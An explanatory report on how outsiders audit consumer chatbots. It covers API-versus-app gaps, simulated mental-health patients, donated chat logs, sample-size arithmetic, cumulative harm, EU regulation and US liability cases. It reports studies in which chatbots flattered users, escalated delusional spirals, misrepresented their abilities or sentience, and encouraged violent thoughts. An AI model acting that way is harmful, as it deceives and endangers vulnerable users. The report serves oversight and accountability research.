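Between March and May 2026, Wang, Baumann and colleagues sent identical prompts to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chatbot apps (*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, 2026). The prompts came from nine standard tests, mostly of knowledge and reasoning, but also of social bias and flattery. The API answers were 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average and more consistent when the researchers repeated a question. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4. Adding published copies of the apps' hidden instructions to the API prompts did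 not reliably close the gap.

They turned memory off, opened a fresh browser for each query and sent each question by both routes within seconds of each other. Even so, they couldn't confirm which model version had answered, or rule out that a company had put their accounts into an A/B test. Testing the app is also slow. Their 1,458 prompts, asked five times each, make 7,290 queries per product. At their limit of 150 queries every three hours, one account would need about six days.

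The differences can be much larger in long conversations. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues tested how ChatGPT responds to users who slide into delusion. The open model Kimi K2 played the user, starting from 14 openings about subjects such as vaccine conspiracies and a sense of having special powers. The team ran each opening for 20 exchanges with GPT-4o and GPT-5, through both the app and the API, for a total of 56 conversations. Research assistants copied the app's messages across by hand and graded each reply for behaviours such as flattery, escalation and suggesting outside help.

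GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as in the app, and it suggested outside help 40 times more often in the app. GPT-5, by contrast, behaved somewhat worse in the app. Auditors therefore can't estimate behaviour in the app by adjusting API results by a fixed amount. In the app, GPT-5 showed about a third as much bad behaviour as GPT-4o, though it still averaged nearly one instance of flattery per reply.

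Kirgis and colleagues also compared their GPT-5 results from early October 2025 with another researcher's from mid-August. Both tests used the same API name and the same 14 openings. In August bad behaviour was about ten times as common as good behaviour, and by October the ratio had roughly reversed. An auditor who published the August result in October would have described a model that customers could no longer use. Each test had only 14 conversations, graded by a version of GPT-5, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but a reversal that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

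Some chatbots have no API. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) suggests that an outsider either test such a chatbot by hand or build a copy and run a small manual check that the two behave alike. Its example is Khanmigo, a tutoring chatbot that requires a paid subscription. A copy is poorly suited to studying how memory or unannounced updates change the product, because it has neither.

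### Simulated patients and donated chats

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, had a language model play 30 troubled users. Each user combined one of five conditions, such as depression or mania, with one of six aims, such as seeking permission for something risky. The team ran 810 conversations with nine chatbots, and another model scored the replies from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest scores and Grok 4 the highest, and newer versions mostly did better than older ones. Simulated healthy users received significantly less concerning replies, so the chatbots were responding to the signs of illness.

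The scores also depend on which models simulate the users and mark the replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02 when Anthropic's models, including Sonnet 4.5 itself, did both, and 1.9 when OpenAI's GPT-5 did. Weilnhammer and colleagues checked the marking against 27 clinicians, who agreed with the software slightly more than with each other. The researchers also told the simulated users to try to provoke a failure, so the results show what a chatbot can do under pressure from a vulnerable person, but not how often real patients get such replies.

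*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 391,562 messages from chats donated by 19 people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The researchers used a language model to label each message. All 19 people had received messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its abilities or its sentience. The researchers left out logs without signs of delusion, so the study can't show how common such conversations are.

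Two researchers read all 133 messages that the software had labeled as users' violent thoughts and confirmed only 82. The paper also gives conflicting figures for some results. It puts the share of flattering chatbot messages at over 70% in one place and over 80% in another, and the share of cases in which chatbots encouraged violent thoughts at 17% in one place and a third in another. The 17% appears to be the share of cases in which they discouraged violence.

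Larger collections of chats have similar gaps. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) began with 553 transcripts donated by users of Replika and Character.AI, who chose what to share. Only 145 remained after role play and very short chats were removed. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people used their GDPR rights to obtain their ChatGPT histories and gave them to the researchers. These histories are a good record of what the assistant wrote to each person, but they don't show what it would have written to someone else.

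*The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) used a method that could supply that comparison. Volunteers asked ChatGPT a fixed list of questions from their own accounts with memory on, starting a new chat each time. An auditor could have each volunteer ask again with memory off, which would give nearly the same kind of evidence as Milli's browser extension. The audit would not cover the questions volunteers ask in their everyday use.

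### How many test conversations are enough?

Suppose an assistant behaves badly towards 2% of its users. An auditor who runs n separate conversations, each with a different user who resembles the real ones, will see the behaviour at least once with probability

1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

Setting this to 0.95 gives n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3, so the auditor needs only 149 conversations if the test users resemble real ones. The table shows how the same test performs when they don't.

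| Test users | Chance of seeing the behaviour in about 150 conversations | Needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| A fair sample; affected users always see it | 95% | 149 conversations |
| A fair sample; affected users see it in one conversation in four | 53% | 598 conversations |
| Half as many affected users as in real life | 78% | 299 conversations |
| Ten invented people with 15 conversations each | 18% | 149 different people |
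| Nobody with the memory or history that triggers it | 0% | No number is enough |

The row with ten invented people describes a common shortcut. Repeating a conversation with the same character tells the auditor more about that character but adds no new kinds of user. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) compares simulated people with two real datasets and finds that a fixed description makes each character behave almost the same in every situation, far more consistently than real people do. The 2% may not be a fixed group, since a usually sceptical person may be easy to flatter in the week after a divorce.

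The same work tried to fix this by letting the situation decide which side of a character the language model acts out. This method came closer to the real data on all five personality traits tested. It also reproduced the overall effect of trust in a study of adverts for clinical trials, but not the study's central result, that the best advert depends on how much a person trusts the healthcare system. An audit for targeting looks for this kind of dependence between the person and the message.

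An audit can also find nothing when the behaviour affects many people. If the auditor finds no sign of it in 149 fair conversations, they can be 95% confident that it affects no more than about 2% of users, which is 20 million people for a product with a billion users. Lowering that limit to 100,000 people would take about 30,000 conversations, and the auditor would have to start again after each update.

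An auditor who can guess what triggers the harmful behavior needs far fewer conversations. If the model gives harmful advice to nine out of ten users whose profile says that they depend on the chatbot, conversations with two such users will reveal it 99% of the time. Williams's models passed standard tests that did not include the users who triggered the behavior.

### Harm that builds up

Some harm comes only from many outputs together, so a perfect record of test replies would still miss it. In 2022 a coroner concluded that material on Instagram and Pinterest had contributed to the death of Molly Russell, a London schoolgirl who died from an act of self-harm in 2017, aged 14. The coroner found that the platforms' algorithms had pushed material she had not requested. The inquest heard that she had saved, liked or shared about 16,300 Instagram posts in her last six months, and that about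 2,100 of them, nearly twelve a day, concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. A moderator who looked at one sad quotation among them might have seen little reason to remove it. Help Net Security's *Sycophantic chatbots and the harms that build over many chats* compares her case with long conversations with chatbots.

The same thing can happen with replies. Suppose each agreeable reply raises by 10% the odds that a user gives to a false belief. One reply takes a user from 20% sure to 21.6%, a change that few experiments could detect. Thirty replies multiply the odds by about 17 and leave the user 81% sure. Thirty posts with the same effect would do the same. The example overstates the speed, because real people forget and hear other opinions. Still, a check that passes one such reply will pass all thirty.

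An auditor can test conversations for this more easily than feeds, because a whole conversation can be played out in minutes. In the audit of simulated patients, concerning behaviour rose with each exchange, fastest for users with mania or psychosis. Some conversations worsened gradually, while others went wrong after the first reply and did not recover. Because a conversation stopped once the chatbot had clearly failed, its worst reply often came last, which may explain part of the rise.

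Averages can hide when in a conversation a model suggests outside help. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-5 did so about equally often in the app. GPT-4o's suggestions peaked around the fourth exchange and then declined, whereas GPT-5 made more of them as the conversation went on, when a user in trouble would need them most.

Weeks of use are much harder to test than twenty exchanges. Moore and colleagues found that conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side. The romance may have kept people talking, or people who were going to talk for hours anyway may have been more likely to express romantic interest. A company could run an experiment to find out which, but researchers can't tell from donated chats alone.

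A platform can check whether harmful posts are accumulating by measuring how much of each user's feed in a month concerned self-harm, since the posts already have labels. An assistant's developer would need software to read months of private conversations, which raises privacy objections. Moore and colleagues suggest that companies share anonymised reports of harm, including borderline cases, with independent researchers. Few companies are likely to volunteer these reports, so outsiders need a legal right to them.

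### European law

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives outsiders some of what they need for an audit. Online platforms must state the main parameters of their recommender systems, the law's term for software that ranks or suggests content. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* lists further duties for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess the risks they pose, pay for a yearly outside audit, open data to vetted researchers and keep a public archive of adverts. If they use recommender systems, they must also offer a version that doesn't rely on profiling the user, which an auditor can compare with the profiled version. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide revenue.

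Researchers don't always get the data they have a right to. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give them access to public data.

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, because it can search the web to answer a prompt. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the extra duties apply by January 2027, and OpenAI must assess risks that include harm to minors and to users' mental well-being.

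It is less clear how far the duties apply to ordinary conversation. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that OpenAI's figure of 159.1 million EU users covers only search, and that much of what people do in ChatGPT involves no search. They think the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but the Commission has not yet decided this. It has, however, claimed powers to examine the functions behind ChatGPT, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*.

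Researchers whom regulators have vetted will be able to request internal data to study risks to society. Others, including researchers at nonprofits, will be able to use whatever is publicly accessible on the service. Vermeulen and Lemoine welcome both kinds of access, but public access was designed for posts that anyone can see and will probably yield little from a product whose replies are private. Regulators also have to decide what counts as a version of an assistant without profiling. It might mean turning memory off, though the assistant would still adapt to everything the user had said in the conversation.

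The AI Act, the EU's other main law in this area, regulates AI models and particular uses of AI. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, and developers of the most powerful ones must also test for and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm and requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a machine. The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model and evaluate it, but the Act does not give independent researchers a right to data like the one in the DSA.

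The two laws therefore overlap only partly, and Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* predicts that companies will need to do substantial work to reconcile them. The difference matters most for companion chatbots. An app that never searches the web would not qualify under the reasoning used to include ChatGPT, so researchers may have the weakest legal access to the chatbots that people confide in most.

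### American liability

The United States has no equivalent of the DSA, so a lot depends on whether people can sue. Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what somebody else posted. A company that hosts a harmful video can say that a user made it. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* explains that this defence suits assistants badly because the model writes the reply. A developer would have to argue that text composed for one user came from the millions of people whose writing was in the training data.

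Legal protection for feeds is weakening too. In a California case, a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a minor, and on 9 June 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict. The judge reasoned that Instagram's design features had harmed the plaintiff regardless of the content, so Section 230 did not apply. Meta expects to win on appeal. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court went further and treated TikTok's recommendations as the company's own expression. If other courts adopt that view, the law would treat ranking a post and writing a reply much more alike.

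Some cases fall between hosting and writing. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, describes two California suits over Meta's use of generative AI to alter or improve adverts that other people had placed. In both, the court declined to set a fixed rule and treated whether Meta had contributed enough to lose its protection as a question of fact. A platform whose feed rewrites users' posts would face the same uncertainty.

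As of October 2025, no court had ruled on whether Section 230 covers AI-generated content (Fortune, 2025), and developers have had reasons not to seek a ruling. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued after ChatGPT falsely linked him to embezzlement. OpenAI won on ordinary defamation grounds without invoking Section 230. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* suggests that the company avoided the risk of a ruling that AI output isn't speech, which could also cost it First Amendment protection.

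People who sue over chatbots now mostly argue that the product is defective. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her son, who had used companion chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the claim go forward and treated the app as a product. According to Moody's, in *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026*, the judge relied on alleged design defects, such as the lack of age checks, rather than on the ideas in the messages. This early ruling did not decide fault.

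OpenAI is contesting the same point. Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, reports that in October the company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that the company isn't liable when a criminal uses factual information.

These early rulings affect auditing as well as damages. If a case survives a motion to dismiss, it can move to discovery, where the plaintiff can demand internal documents, test results and chat logs. Section 230 has often ended suits about posts before discovery. If judges keep letting cases about chatbots proceed, lawyers may obtain records of what developers trained their assistants to do, which test conversations can't reveal.
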